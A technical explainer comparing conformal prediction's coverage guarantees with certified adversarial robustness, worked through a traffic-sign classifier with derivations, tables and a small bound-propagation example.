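# Conformal prediction and certified robustness: what each guarantee covers

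## The two guarantees and the question each answers

Conformal prediction and certified robustness each attach a mathematical guarantee to the output of a machine-learning model. Conformal prediction replaces the model's single answer with a set of possible answers and bounds the probability that the set misses the right one. Certified robustness keeps the single answer and proves that slightly altering the input would not have changed it.

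The example throughout is a carmaker's trained neural network, which takes a small colour photograph of a traffic sign and identifies which of 40 kinds of sign it shows. The photograph is 32 pixels by 32, with three colour values per pixel, so the network receives a list of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1. The carmaker also has 999 correctly labelled photographs that it kept out of training. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) recommends about this many for most purposes. The example uses 999 because the conformal method also counts the new photograph being classified, which brings the total to 1,000 and simplifies the arithmetic.

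The carmaker worries about misreading and tampering. Misreading is when the network gets an ordinary photograph wrong, such as by classifying a sun-bleached 50 sign as an 80. Tampering is when someone makes a change too small for a person to notice to a photograph the network classifies correctly, and the change causes the network to classify it as something else.

### One formula each

Against misreading, conformal prediction gives the carmaker a set of labels $C(X)$ for each new photograph $X$, and over honest draws this set contains the true label $Y$ with probability at least $1-\alpha$:

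$$P(Y \in C(X)) \ge 1 - \alpha$$

The carmaker chooses $\alpha$, the error rate it will tolerate; $\alpha = 0.1$ means 90% coverage. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in the standard textbook, *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, stress that the inequality holds however poor the model is. But a poor model produces large sets, and a set containing 30 of the 40 signs is of no use to a car.

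Against tampering, a certificate for one particular photograph $x$ guarantees that the network $f$ gives the same label to every version $x'$ of it within a stated limit:

$$f(x') = f(x) \quad \text{for every } x' \in B(x)$$

Here $B(x)$ is the set of altered versions that the limit allows. The coverage formula contains a probability, and its $X$ is a capital letter because the photograph is random, whereas the certificate concerns one fixed photograph. The certificate's formula also doesn't include the true label $Y$.

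### The terms behind the coverage formula

*Honest data* are inputs that come from the deployment source and that nobody chose or altered to cause errors. A photograph of a sign half covered in snow is honest if the car's camera happened to take it. A clear, unaltered photograph is not honest if someone searched a million recordings for one that the network misreads and then fed it to the car.

The conformal guarantee requires the data points to be *exchangeable*, which means that reordering them doesn't change their joint distribution. Formally, $Z_1, \dots, Z_n$ are exchangeable if $(Z_1, \dots, Z_n)$ has the same distribution as $(Z_{\sigma(1)}, \dots, Z_{\sigma(n)})$ for every reordering $\sigma$. Independent draws from one source meet this condition, but so do some dependent ones. Suppose the carmaker pools a year's recordings, picks 1,000 photographs at random without taking any of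 them twice, labels 999 and treats the last as new. The picks are not independent, since each one removes a photograph from the pool, but every order is equally likely. If the 999 instead come from June and the new one from December, the snowy photograph always comes last, so the orders are no longer equally likely and exchangeability fails.

The 999 photographs are the *calibration set*: labelled data that the carmaker keeps out of training and uses to set a threshold. The threshold applies to a *nonconformity score*, a number for how badly a candidate label fits a photograph according to the model. A common choice, and the one with which Angelopoulos and Bates begin, is one minus the probability that the network assigns to the label. Say the network looks at a photograph and gives 0.70 to "limit 50", 0.25 to "limit 80", 0.03 to "limit 30" and crumbs to everything else. The scores are then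 0.30, 0.75 and 0.97. Higher is worse. (Some papers turn the sign round and speak of conformity scores, where higher is better. Zargarbashi and Bojchevski (2025), in *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate*, do so, and nothing of substance changes.)

If the threshold computed from the calibration photographs is 0.80, the method keeps every label that scores 0.80 or less, and the *prediction set* for this photograph is {limit 50, limit 80}. If the sign had been a 30, the set would not have contained the true label. *Coverage* is the probability that the set contains the true label.

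### The terms behind the certificate

The *clean input* is the input before any adversary alters it. In the example, it is the photograph as it left the camera, before malicious software could alter it on the way to the car's computer. The computer has only the version that reaches it and generally cannot tell whether that version is clean.

A *threat model* states what the adversary may change, by how much, and what the adversary knows. For the carmaker, we assume the adversary may change any of the 3,072 numbers by a limited amount and has a full copy of the network, but cannot alter the network itself or the 999 calibration photographs. Security researchers call full knowledge of the model the white-box setting, which *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples* (Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) assumes. Tampering with the input at the time of use, while leaving the training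 and calibration data alone, is called evasion. Other attacks, such as planting a hidden behaviour in the network during training, need their own threat models.

"A limited amount" calls for a measure of distance between two images. The literature mostly uses one of two:

$$\|x'-x\|_\infty = \max_i |x'_i - x_i| \qquad\qquad \|x'-x\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i (x'_i - x_i)^2}$$

The $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single number. The $\ell_2$ norm is straight-line distance in 3,072 dimensions. The *perturbation ball* $B(x)$ is the set of altered versions of $x$ that the threat model allows, typically everything within some radius of $x$ in one of these norms.

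The two norms limit the adversary in different ways. In an $\ell_\infty$ ball of radius 0.01, all 3,072 numbers may change at once, each by no more than 0.01. In an $\ell_2$ ball of radius 0.5, the limit applies to the combined change, so the adversary can change one number by 0.5 and leave the rest alone, or change all of them by about 0.009. Neither ball contains every change that a person would call small. A black sticker five pixels square on a white part of the sign changes 75 numbers by 1 each, which is an $\ell_\infty$ distance of 1 and an $\ell_2$ distance of about 8.7. Tilting the sign by a few degrees can also take the image far outside either ball. Raghunathan and colleagues acknowledge that a bounded norm is a proxy, which researchers use because "imperceptible" is hard to define.

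A *certificate* is a proof, or a test with a stated failure probability, that the prediction is constant on the perturbation ball. Suppose the network reads a new photograph as "stop", and the carmaker obtains a certificate for it at $\ell_\infty$ radius 0.01. If the camera stores each colour value in 256 steps, a change of 0.01 allows up to two steps up or down, so the ball holds up to $5^{3072}$ storable images. That is too many to test individually, so the certificate establishes by other means, which a later section explains, that the network reads every one of them as "stop".

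### Marginal and pointwise

A *marginal* guarantee holds on average over draws of the data, not for each input or subgroup. A *pointwise* guarantee applies to one given input. Coverage in the formula above is marginal, averaged over draws of both the new photograph and the 999 calibration photographs.

Coverage can be 90% on average even if the prediction sets always fail for one group of inputs. Angelopoulos and Bates show this with two groups of people, and the same example works for photographs of signs. Suppose 90% of the photographs are taken in the daytime and 10% at night, and the prediction sets contain the true label for every daytime photograph and for no night-time one. Coverage is exactly 90%, so the formula holds, but a driver who only goes out after dark gets a wrong set every time. Conformal prediction does not guarantee the stronger property of 90% coverage for each individual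 input, which is called conditional coverage.

A certificate, by contrast, applies to one particular "stop" photograph, whether it was taken by day or night and whether or not someone has tampered with it. It does not cover the next photograph, which needs its own certificate and may not get one. If a certificate has a failure probability, that probability comes from the random numbers the certifying procedure draws, not from which photographs the network encounters on the road.

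### Where the two came from

Conformal prediction goes back to *Learning by Transduction* (1998; online edition 2013), by Gammerman, Vovk and Vapnik of Royal Holloway, University of London. They started from a shortcoming of the support-vector machine, a classifier Vapnik had developed, which predicted very well but gave no usable estimate of how far to trust an individual prediction. They assumed only that the labelled examples came independently from one unknown continuous distribution. Their method tries each possible label on the new point and measures how odd the completed data set would be. It then gives a prediction with a number they called its incertitude. They explained that a prediction with incertitude 0.05 is as likely to fail as a £1 ticket in a fair lottery is to win £20. They tested the method on handwritten 2s and 7s from the US postal service.

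The method still returned a single label with a degree of confidence. The carmaker uses the version with a separate calibration set, which Angelopoulos and colleagues, in their historical notes, trace to work by Papadopoulos and co-workers in 2002. Vovk and others set out the mathematical framework in a 2005 book.

Certified robustness has its origins in attacks on neural networks. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) searched for the smallest $\ell_2$ change to an image that would make a network label it differently. They found a barely visible change for every image they tried, on every network they studied, and called the altered images adversarial examples. Such changes could make a network label images of almost anything as an ostrich.

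They also compared these changes with random noise, which bears directly on the difference between misreading and tampering. Noise heavy enough to make handwritten digits hardly legible still left about half of them correctly classified, while adversarial changes a small fraction as strong left none. They described adversarial examples as low-probability pockets that are hard to hit by random sampling around an image but easy to find by deliberate search. In the same year, Biggio, Corona and colleagues approached the problem from computer security in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2013; online edition 2017), with a gradient-based attack on several widely used classifiers, including support-vector machines. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, then introduced a fast way to produce such inputs and described the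 changes as small but intentionally worst-case perturbations, a description still used.

Stronger attacks broke many of the defences that followed, including distillation and training on the output of Goodfellow's fast method. Researchers had tested each defence against the attacks they knew, which showed only that those attacks failed. Raghunathan and colleagues instead computed a bound that no attack within the ball could exceed. Wong and Kolter (2017), working at the same time, also computed such a bound in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*. Both bounds could be computed quickly enough to use while training the network. Exact verification programs could already prove robustness by 2017, but they could take hours on one input to a network with a few hundred hidden units.

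### Why people mix them up

Each guarantee depends on an assumption, though the phrase that accurately describes it sounds assumption-free. Conformal prediction is "distribution-free", which means that the photographs may follow any distribution, provided that the calibration photographs and the new one are exchangeable. An adversary who alters the new photograph can break exchangeability, as Zargarbashi and Bojchevski point out. In *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security*, Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) describe the guarantees of certified defences as "independent of the particular attack framework". This means that the adversary may use any algorithm, provided that the result stays inside the ball.

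Both guarantees also attach similar-looking numbers to a trained model. A supplier may tell the carmaker that its sign reader has "90% guaranteed coverage", or that it is "certified on 90% of test images". The coverage figure is how often a set of labels contains the truth on unmanipulated photographs. The certification figure is the share of test photographs whose predicted label provably cannot be changed within some radius, and it means little unless the supplier states the radius and the norm. The certified labels may still be wrong, as Wong and Kolter note. The symbol $\alpha$ also has two meanings. It is the permitted rate of misses in conformal prediction, but authors use it for the confidence level of the statistical estimate in randomized smoothing, where the certificate comes from a vote over many noisy copies of the input.

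Cullen and colleagues think the vocabulary does harm. A deployer who hears that a model is certifiably robust may see no need for other security measures, although the certificate covers only one kind of change, up to one size. Their complaint is only about certificates, but it seems to apply equally to a carmaker that hears "guaranteed to contain the true label" and does not ask where the photographs came from.

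## How conformal prediction bounds error on honest data

The carmaker uses *split conformal prediction*, the version of conformal prediction with a separate calibration set. This method sets the threshold by sorting the 999 calibration scores and picking one of them.

### From 999 scores to a prediction set

In the form that Angelopoulos and Bates give it, the procedure has four steps:

1. Train the network on photographs other than the 999.
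2. Run it on each calibration photograph and record the score of the true label, $S_i = s(X_i, Y_i)$, which is again one minus the network's probability for that label.
3. Sort the $n$ scores and take the $k$-th smallest as the threshold $\hat q$, where $k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$ and the brackets mean rounding up.
4. For a new photograph $x$, score all 40 labels and return every label that scores no higher than the threshold:

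$$C(x) = \{\, y : s(x,y) \le \hat q \,\}$$

With $n = 999$ and $\alpha = 0.1$, $k$ is $1000 \times 0.9 = 900$. Suppose the 900th smallest score is 0.80, the threshold used earlier. The network then gave the correct sign a probability of at least 0.20 on 900 of the 999 photographs. A car now photographs a muddy sign, and the network returns these (made-up) probabilities:

| Label | Probability | Score | In the set? |
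|---|---|---|---|
| No overtaking | 0.46 | 0.54 | Yes |
| No overtaking by lorries | 0.31 | 0.69 | Yes |
| End of no overtaking | 0.14 | 0.86 | No |
| The other 37 labels | 0.09 in total | 0.91 or more each | No |

The prediction set is {no overtaking, no overtaking by lorries}. If the network gives "stop" 0.97 for a crisp photograph, the set is {stop}. If a photograph is so blurred that no label reaches 0.20, the set is empty, which counts as a miss.

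When $\alpha$ is below $1/(n+1)$, $k$ is greater than $n$, so there is no $k$-th smallest score. Angelopoulos and Bates then set the threshold to infinity, and the set contains all 40 labels. With the carmaker's 999 photographs, this happens when $\alpha$ is below 0.001, so the carmaker cannot get an informative set at 99.95% coverage, however good its network is.

### The rank argument

Let $S_{1000}$ be the score of the new photograph's true label, which is unavailable to the car. The prediction set consists of the labels that score at most $\hat q$, so it contains the true label exactly when $S_{1000} \le \hat q$.

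Now put all 1,000 scores in order, and assume that no two are equal. If the 1,000 data points are exchangeable, $S_{1000}$ is equally likely to occupy any of the 1,000 places, because swapping the new photograph with any calibration photograph leaves the joint distribution as it was. If it occupies place $r$, then $r-1$ calibration scores lie below it. It is therefore no higher than the 900th smallest calibration score exactly when $r$ is at most 900:

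$$P(Y_{1000} \in C(X_{1000})) = P(r \le 900) = \frac{900}{1000} = 0.9$$

For other values of $n$ and $\alpha$, the probability is $k/(n+1)$. Rounding $(n+1)(1-\alpha)$ up to get $k$ keeps this probability at or above $1-\alpha$ and adds less than $1/(n+1)$. Ties can only raise the coverage, since the set still includes a label whose score equals the threshold.

The argument also explains the $n+1$ in the formula for $k$. With 10 calibration photographs and a 90% coverage target, using $n$ instead would select the ninth smallest score. The new score is one of eleven, so it falls at or below the ninth with probability 9/11, or about 82%. Using $n+1$ selects the tenth, which raises the probability to 10/11, or about 91%.

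The argument uses exchangeability only to claim that the new photograph's score is equally likely to take any place in the ranking. This claim fails for the June and December photographs from the previous section. It would also fail if the network were trained on the calibration photographs, because the network would do unusually well on them, their scores would be unusually low, and the new photograph's score would tend to rank near the top. An attacker who alters only the new photograph can also push its score toward the top.

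The argument does not depend on the network's accuracy. If the scores were pure noise, spread evenly between 0 and 1, the threshold would be about 0.90, each of the 40 labels would have about a 90% chance of scoring below it, and the average set would contain about 36 labels. Coverage would still be 90%. If instead the network gave the correct sign a probability of at least 0.95 on 900 of the calibration photographs, the threshold would be 0.05 or lower and no set could contain more than one label. *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (Vovk, 2012) calls coverage at the stated level *validity* and smallness of the sets *efficiency*. Exchangeability guarantees validity but not efficiency, which depends on the network and the score.

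Angelopoulos and colleagues consider the choice of score the most important decision in applying the method. According to Angelopoulos and Bates, the score used here gives the smallest sets on average, but it tends to cover hard groups of inputs too rarely and easy ones too often. They describe an alternative, *adaptive prediction sets*, whose score adds up the probabilities from the most likely label down to the candidate. For the muddy sign, the first three labels would score 0.46, 0.77 and 0.91. With this score, a blurred photograph whose probability is spread over many labels tends to get a long list instead of an empty set. The carmaker must compute a new threshold from the same 999 photographs, but the rank argument applies unchanged.

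The 999 photographs in the separate calibration set cannot also be used to train the network. *Full* conformal prediction, the older form of the method, uses all the labelled data for both training and calibration, but it generally has to refit the model for every candidate label of every new input, which is impractical for a large neural network.

### What the probability ranges over

Marginal coverage also averages over calibration sets, as Massena, Andéol and colleagues (2025) state in their version of the theorem in *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks*. If many carmakers with the same network each collected their own 999 photographs, computed a threshold from them and built a prediction set for one new photograph, about 90% of those sets, or slightly more, would contain the true label.

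In practice, a carmaker draws one calibration set and uses the resulting threshold for every photograph its cars take. The threshold's coverage over those photographs is fixed but unknown to the carmaker, and it may be below 0.90.

How far below is a question with an exact answer if the draws are independent and the scores are continuous. Let $F(t)$ be the probability that the true label of a fresh photograph scores at most $t$. The carmaker's coverage is then $F(\hat q)$. Applying $F$ to the calibration scores turns them into 999 independent numbers spread uniformly between 0 and 1, and the coverage is the 900th smallest of these. The $k$-th smallest of $n$ such numbers follows a standard distribution, $\text{Beta}(k,\, n+1-k)$, so

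$$F(\hat q) \sim \text{Beta}(900, 100), \qquad \text{mean } 0.90, \qquad \text{standard deviation } \sqrt{\frac{0.9 \times 0.1}{1001}} \approx 0.009$$

The distribution of coverage across possible calibration sets depends only on $n$ and $\alpha$, not on the network or the kind of photograph. Close to half of these sets give coverage a little below 0.90, but only about 2% give less than 0.88.

With 99 calibration photographs, the threshold is the 90th smallest score and coverage follows $\text{Beta}(90, 10)$. The mean is still 0.90, but the standard deviation rises to about 0.030. About 24% of calibration sets give coverage below 0.88, and about 6% give coverage below 0.85. The theorem gives the same guarantee for both sizes, so a supplier who quotes "90% coverage" should also say how many calibration points it used.

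The carmaker may prefer a statement about the calibration set that it actually has, such as 95% confidence that its own coverage is at least 0.90. It can get this by taking a higher threshold. Vovk gives a simple recipe for independent draws, which replaces $\alpha$ with

$$\alpha' = \alpha - \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

where $\delta$ is the permitted chance of an unlucky calibration set. For $\delta = 0.05$ this gives $\alpha' \approx 0.061$, and the threshold becomes the 939th smallest score. The recipe is cautious because it relies on a general inequality. Vovk's exact version uses the binomial distribution and needs only about the 915th.

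The spread also matters for testing. Suppose the carmaker labels 1,000 further photographs and measures the fraction of prediction sets that contain the true label. This fraction varies with both the calibration draw and the test draw, and its standard deviation is about 1.3 percentage points by Angelopoulos and Bates's formula. Coverage of 88% therefore doesn't suggest a programming error, but 84% would be a good reason to look for one or to check whether the new photographs come from the same source.

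### Coverage for each individual photograph

A driver approaching a junction cares about the sign ahead more than about an average over all signs. The guarantee that would answer this concern is conditional coverage:

$$P(Y \in C(X) \mid X = x) \ge 1 - \alpha \quad \text{for every } x$$

Vovk proved that no method can guarantee conditional coverage for every possible distribution and still give useful prediction sets. A method with that guarantee would have to include each label with probability at least $1-\alpha$ at almost every input that has zero probability of recurring exactly. With 40 signs and $\alpha = 0.1$, the average set at such inputs would contain at least 36 of them. Vovk describes the result as a version of a lemma in Lei and Wasserman's 2014 journal paper.

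The proof compares two worlds that differ only in a tiny region of images around a clear photograph of a stop sign. Suppose that in the first world the method leaves "no entry" out of the set more than 10% of the time for images in this region, as any useful method should. In the second world, every image in the region shows a no-entry sign. If the region is small enough, 999 calibration photographs will almost certainly include none from it, so they look the same in both worlds. The method must then leave out "no entry" just as often in the second world, where it is the true label. Coverage in the region therefore falls below 90%, which contradicts the assumption that it is at least 90%. The same reasoning works for each of the other labels.

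The second world is absurd, because images that look like stop signs do not show no-entry signs. But to rule it out, the carmaker has to assume something about how labels vary between similar images, and distribution-free methods make no such assumption. Useful sets with conditional coverage exist for data that follow a known kind of model. Vovk cites an example for the Gaussian linear model, and Lei and Wasserman built sets for predicting a number that approach conditional coverage as the amount of data grows.

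A procedure can meet the conditional requirement without even looking at the photograph. If it returns all 40 labels with probability 0.9 and an empty set with probability 0.1, every photograph gets exactly 90% coverage. The average set has 36 labels, which matches Vovk's lower bound, so the bound cannot be any higher.

The theorem exempts inputs that have a positive probability of recurring, which can technically include digital photographs, because a camera can produce only finitely many different images. But the exemption doesn't help the carmaker much, because the carmaker would need many calibration photographs identical to the new one in all 3,072 numbers.

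In *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019), Barber, Candès and colleagues looked for guarantees between the marginal and the conditional that remain possible without assumptions. *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) summarizes their results as showing that difficulties persist even for weaker targets. One weaker target is 90% coverage within every possible group that makes up at least 10% of the photographs. A crude way to reach it is to run the ordinary method at 99%. At most 1% of all photographs are then missed, so even if all the misses fell in one such group, its miss rate would be at most 10%. This raises the threshold from the 900th smallest score to the 990th, which makes the sets larger for every photograph.

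### Calibrating group by group

If the carmaker can name the groups it cares about in advance, it can use *group-wise calibration*, which runs the conformal procedure separately on each group. Suppose 900 of the calibration photographs were taken in the daytime and 99 at night. The daytime threshold is the 811th smallest of the 900 daytime scores, and the night-time threshold is the 90th smallest of the 99 night-time scores. The car checks the time, or how dark the image is, and applies the matching threshold. The rank argument now holds within each group, so the sets contain the true label for at least 90% of night-time photographs on average, though the night-time sets may be larger than they were with a single threshold.

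This guarantee is still marginal, but over a smaller population, so coverage may be poor for night-time photographs taken in rain. It also depends on fewer calibration points, and night-time coverage therefore now follows the wider $\text{Beta}(90, 10)$ distribution.

The carmaker can also group the calibration photographs by true label, even though the car does not know the true label of a new photograph. The car checks each candidate sign against a threshold computed only from calibration photographs of that sign. "Stop" enters the set if its score is no higher than the threshold for stop signs, and "no entry" enters if its score is no higher than the threshold for no-entry signs. Each kind of sign then gets its own coverage guarantee.

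Vovk tested the label-wise version on 4,601 messages labelled as legitimate email or spam. He used 2,602 for training, 999 for calibration and 1,000 for testing, permitted a 5% miss rate, and repeated the experiment with eight random seeds. These are the average results:

| Calibration | Misses, all messages | Misses, email | Misses, spam | Sets with both labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold | 5.75% | 3.64% | 9.06% | 0.41% |
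| One threshold per label | 5.11% | 5.10% | 5.15% | 1.15% |

A single threshold gave an overall miss rate near the target, but missed spam about two and a half times as often as email. Separate thresholds for spam and email removed nearly all of that gap, and the share of uninformative sets rose by less than one percentage point. With a single threshold, the miss rate in individual runs ranged from 4.1% to 7.7%, so the result for one calibration set can differ from the average over many. The single threshold's miss rate also varied with message content, not only with the label. It missed 6.70% of messages with a low proportion of dollar signs and 2.86% of the others.

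With two labels and 999 calibration points, every category was large, but the carmaker has 40 signs and an average of only 25 photographs of each. For a rare sign with eight calibration photographs, $k$ is 9 and there is no ninth score, so the method has to include that sign in every prediction set. Vovk suggests keeping a typical category above about 100 examples. The carmaker could merge signs into families, such as speed limits and warnings, or collect more photographs of the rare ones.

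Separate thresholds also allow separate error rates. Vovk points out that losing a real email does more harm than letting in some spam. Missing a stop sign is also worse than missing a parking sign, so the carmaker could require 99% coverage for stop signs and 90% for the rest. It would need at least 99 calibration photographs of stop signs, since $\alpha$ cannot usefully be smaller than $1/(n+1)$.

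To find where coverage is poor, Angelopoulos and Bates recommend measuring it separately for each group on further labelled data and reporting the lowest figure. If there are no obvious groups, they compare coverage across prediction sets of different sizes. If sets with one label contain the truth 97% of the time and sets with four labels only 75%, the sets are not growing enough on hard photographs. Such a check can reveal a problem, but it doesn't guarantee coverage for groups that nobody measured. This limitation matters most when an attacker chooses which photographs the car sees.

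Newer methods go beyond separate groups. *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (2026) describes a condition that Deng and others used in 2023 and Gibbs and others in 2025:

$$E\big[\,h(X)\,\big(\mathbf 1\{Y \in C(X)\} - (1-\alpha)\big)\,\big] = 0$$

Here $\mathbf 1\{\cdot\}$ is 1 when the set contains the true label and 0 otherwise, and $h$ is a chosen function of the input. If $h$ is always 1, the condition requires marginal coverage of exactly $1-\alpha$. If $h$ is 1 for images taken at night and 0 for those taken by day, it requires coverage of exactly $1-\alpha$ at night. If $h$ varies smoothly, for example with the brightness of the image, the condition can't be expressed by dividing inputs into separate groups.

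### Errors other than a missing label

Coverage counts every prediction set as either right or wrong, which does not suit every task. Suppose the carmaker has a second network that processes a whole street scene and gives each of the 40 kinds of sign a probability of being present. One pole may carry several signs. A set that contains three of the four signs on a pole is better than one that contains none, but both count as complete failures under miscoverage.

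*Conformal risk control*, which Angelopoulos and others introduced in 2022, bounds the average of a loss that the user chooses. Let $C_\lambda(x)$ be the set of signs to which the network gives a probability of at least $1-\lambda$. Raising $\lambda$ adds signs to the set. A suitable loss for the street scenes is the share of the signs present that the set leaves out:

$$\ell(C_\lambda(x), y) = 1 - \frac{|\,y \cap C_\lambda(x)\,|}{|\,y\,|}$$

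where $y$ is now the set of all signs in the scene. Leaving out one sign of four costs 0.25. The method works for any loss that has a maximum value $B$ and never rises as $\lambda$ rises. Write $\hat R(\lambda)$ for the average loss on the $n$ calibration scenes. The rule is to take the smallest $\lambda$ that satisfies an inequality:

$$\hat\lambda = \inf\left\{\lambda : \frac{n}{n+1}\,\hat R(\lambda) + \frac{B}{n+1} \le \alpha\right\} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad E\big[\ell(C_{\hat\lambda}(X), Y)\big] \le \alpha$$

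With 999 calibration scenes, $B = 1$ and $\alpha = 0.1$, the carmaker starts with a small $\lambda$ and raises it until the losses on the calibration scenes add up to at most 99. The sets then leave out, on average, at most 10% of the signs in a new scene from the same source. Angelopoulos and Bates apply the same loss to medical images of gut polyps, where it is the share of a polyp's pixels that the model fails to mark.

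The proof extends the rank argument. Let $\lambda^*$ be the smallest value at which the average loss over all 1,000 scenes, including the new one, is at most $\alpha$. The carmaker cannot compute $\lambda^*$ without knowing the loss on the new scene, so it chooses $\hat\lambda$ by assuming that loss takes its worst possible value, $B$. As a result, $\hat\lambda$ is never smaller than $\lambda^*$, and the loss on the new scene is no greater at $\hat\lambda$ than at $\lambda^*$. Since $\lambda^*$ does not depend on the order of the scenes, under exchangeability the new scene's expected loss at $\lambda^*$ equals the expected average over all 1,000, which is at most $\alpha$.

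Ordinary conformal prediction is the special case in which the loss is 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise. A total loss of at most 99 then means that the prediction sets for at least 900 of the 999 calibration examples contain the true label, so the threshold is again the 900th smallest score.

Risk control has the same limitations as ordinary coverage. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski note in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) that the risk can exceed $\alpha$ for a particular calibration set and that the bound does not hold separately for each input, class or subgroup. An average loss of 0.1 could mean that the sets miss a tenth of the signs in every scene, or all the signs in a tenth of the scenes.

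The requirement that the loss never rises with $\lambda$ excludes some natural choices, such as the share of returned signs that are not in the scene, which can go up or down as the set grows. For such losses, Angelopoulos and Bates describe a method called Learn then Test. It uses the calibration data to test, for each candidate $\lambda$, the hypothesis that the true risk is above $\alpha$. It keeps only the values for which it rejects this hypothesis after correcting for the number of tests. With $\alpha$ and $\delta$ both at 0.1, the carmaker has at most a 10% chance of drawing a calibration set that leads it to choose a $\lambda$ whose true risk is above 10%.

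## How a certificate bounds the effect of a small perturbation

A certificate requires only the network and the photograph in question, without any calibration photographs. Because the ball around that photograph contains too many images to test one by one, certification methods calculate how much the network's output could change within it. If the output cannot change enough for another label to overtake the predicted one, the photograph receives a certificate.

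The calculation usually overestimates the movement. A method is *sound* if it certifies only photographs whose prediction is constant on the ball, and *complete* if it certifies all of them. Overestimating keeps a method sound but makes it incomplete, because it fails to certify some photographs whose prediction no permitted change could flip. As Zargarbashi and colleagues point out, the lack of a certificate therefore does not show that a photograph is vulnerable.

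### Bound propagation

*Bound propagation* replaces every number inside the network with a range. The method is easiest to follow on a tiny network that reads two numbers and chooses between "stop" and "no entry":

$$z_1 = x_1 + x_2, \quad z_2 = x_1 - x_2, \quad h_i = \max(0, z_i), \quad m = h_1 - h_2 - 0.2$$

The function $\max(0, z)$, called ReLU, keeps positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. The network outputs "stop" when $m$ is positive. For the clean input $(0.5, 0.3)$, $m$ is 0.4.

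Now let an adversary change each input by up to 0.05, or by up to 0.15. The ranges follow by simple arithmetic, and the lowest $m$ comes from pairing the lowest $h_1$ with the highest $h_2$:

| Quantity | Clean value | Range at radius 0.05 | Range at radius 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 0.5 | 0.45 to 0.55 | 0.35 to 0.65 |
| $x_2$ | 0.3 | 0.25 to 0.35 | 0.15 to 0.45 |
| $z_1$ | 0.8 | 0.70 to 0.90 | 0.50 to 1.10 |
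| $z_2$ | 0.2 | 0.10 to 0.30 | −0.10 to 0.50 |
| $h_1$ | 0.8 | 0.70 to 0.90 | 0.50 to 1.10 |
| $h_2$ | 0.2 | 0.10 to 0.30 | 0 to 0.50 |
| $m$ | 0.4 | 0.20 to 0.60 | −0.20 to 0.90 |

At radius 0.05, $m$ stays positive, so the network outputs "stop" on the whole ball and the input is certified. At 0.15, the computed range for $m$ includes negative numbers, so the method can't certify the input, even though the prediction is constant there too. For $m$ to reach −0.20, $h_1$ and $h_2$ would both have to be 0.50, but the first requires $x_1 = 0.35$ and the second requires $x_1 = 0.65$. Interval bounds ignore that both neurons depend on the same $x_1$. On this input they certify only radii below 0.1, while the true limit is 0.2.

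Tighter methods keep a formula for each neuron in terms of the inputs instead of just a range. At radius 0.15, however, $z_2$ may be positive or negative, so no single linear formula describes $h_2$. *Branch-and-bound* treats the two cases separately. If $z_2 \ge 0$, then $m = 2x_2 - 0.2$, which is at least 0.10. If $z_2 < 0$, then $h_2 = 0$ and $m = x_1 + x_2 - 0.2$, which is at least 0.30. Since $m$ is positive in both cases, the input gets a certificate at radius 0.15.

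Each neuron of uncertain sign can double the number of cases, so 30 of them can produce over a billion. Practical tools split only some neurons and enclose the others between straight lines. One tool, α,β-CROWN, computes these linear bounds on a graphics processor, tightens them by gradient ascent, and uses each split to tighten them further. It won the field's annual contest this year. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report on the contest in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*.

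Eleven teams submitted tools, compared with eight in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). The 2026 rules give 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, nothing for running out of time, and −150 for a wrong answer, which cancels fifteen correct ones. The organisers rarely know the right answer in advance, so when two tools disagree, the one that reports a violation has to produce an input that causes it.

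The contest compares tools on fixed problems, so a team's rank does not measure what share of a real system's inputs would get certificates. It also allows far more time than a car has. A benchmark may take up to six hours, or 3.6 minutes per problem if it contains 100. According to Massena and colleagues, the computation needed for verification grows quadratically with the number of neurons and layers. Cullen and colleagues note that, to get usable bounds, developers often have to train the network with an extra loss term that rewards tight bounds.

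### Lipschitz bounds

A different approach limits how steeply the network's output can change anywhere. A network has *Lipschitz constant* at most $L$ if its outputs never move more than $L$ times as far as its inputs:

$$\|f(x') - f(x)\|_2 \le L\,\|x' - x\|_2$$

Here $f(x)$ is the list of 40 raw scores, one per sign, from which the network picks the highest. Let $M$ be the margin, the highest score minus the second highest. For the runner-up to catch up, the top score must fall and the runner-up must rise by a combined total of $M$. The shortest movement that achieves this is for each to move by $M/2$, which is a distance of $M/\sqrt{2}$ in the space of scores. An adversary who moves the input by less than $R$ cannot cause it:

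$$R = \frac{M}{\sqrt{2}\,L}$$

If $L = 1$ and the network scores "stop" at 1.9 and "no entry" at 1.2, the margin is 0.7 and the certified $\ell_2$ radius is about 0.49. Once the carmaker has a value for $L$, each certificate requires one run of the network and one division.

It is hard to find a tight upper bound $L$ on a network's Lipschitz constant. The standard method multiplies the constants of the individual layers, but Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, warn that this product can be very loose. Ten layers that can each double a distance give $L = 1024$, even if each layer hardly stretches the direction that the previous layer stretches most. The certified radius may then be hundreds of times too small.

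The product is exact for the tiny network above. Its first layer multiplies every distance by $\sqrt{2}$, ReLU never increases a distance, and the final subtraction multiplies distances by at most $\sqrt{2}$, so $L = 2$. The label changes when the network's single output crosses zero, so the radius is $m/L = 0.4/2 = 0.2$. Lowering $x_2$ from 0.3 to 0.1 brings $m$ to zero, so no larger radius is possible.

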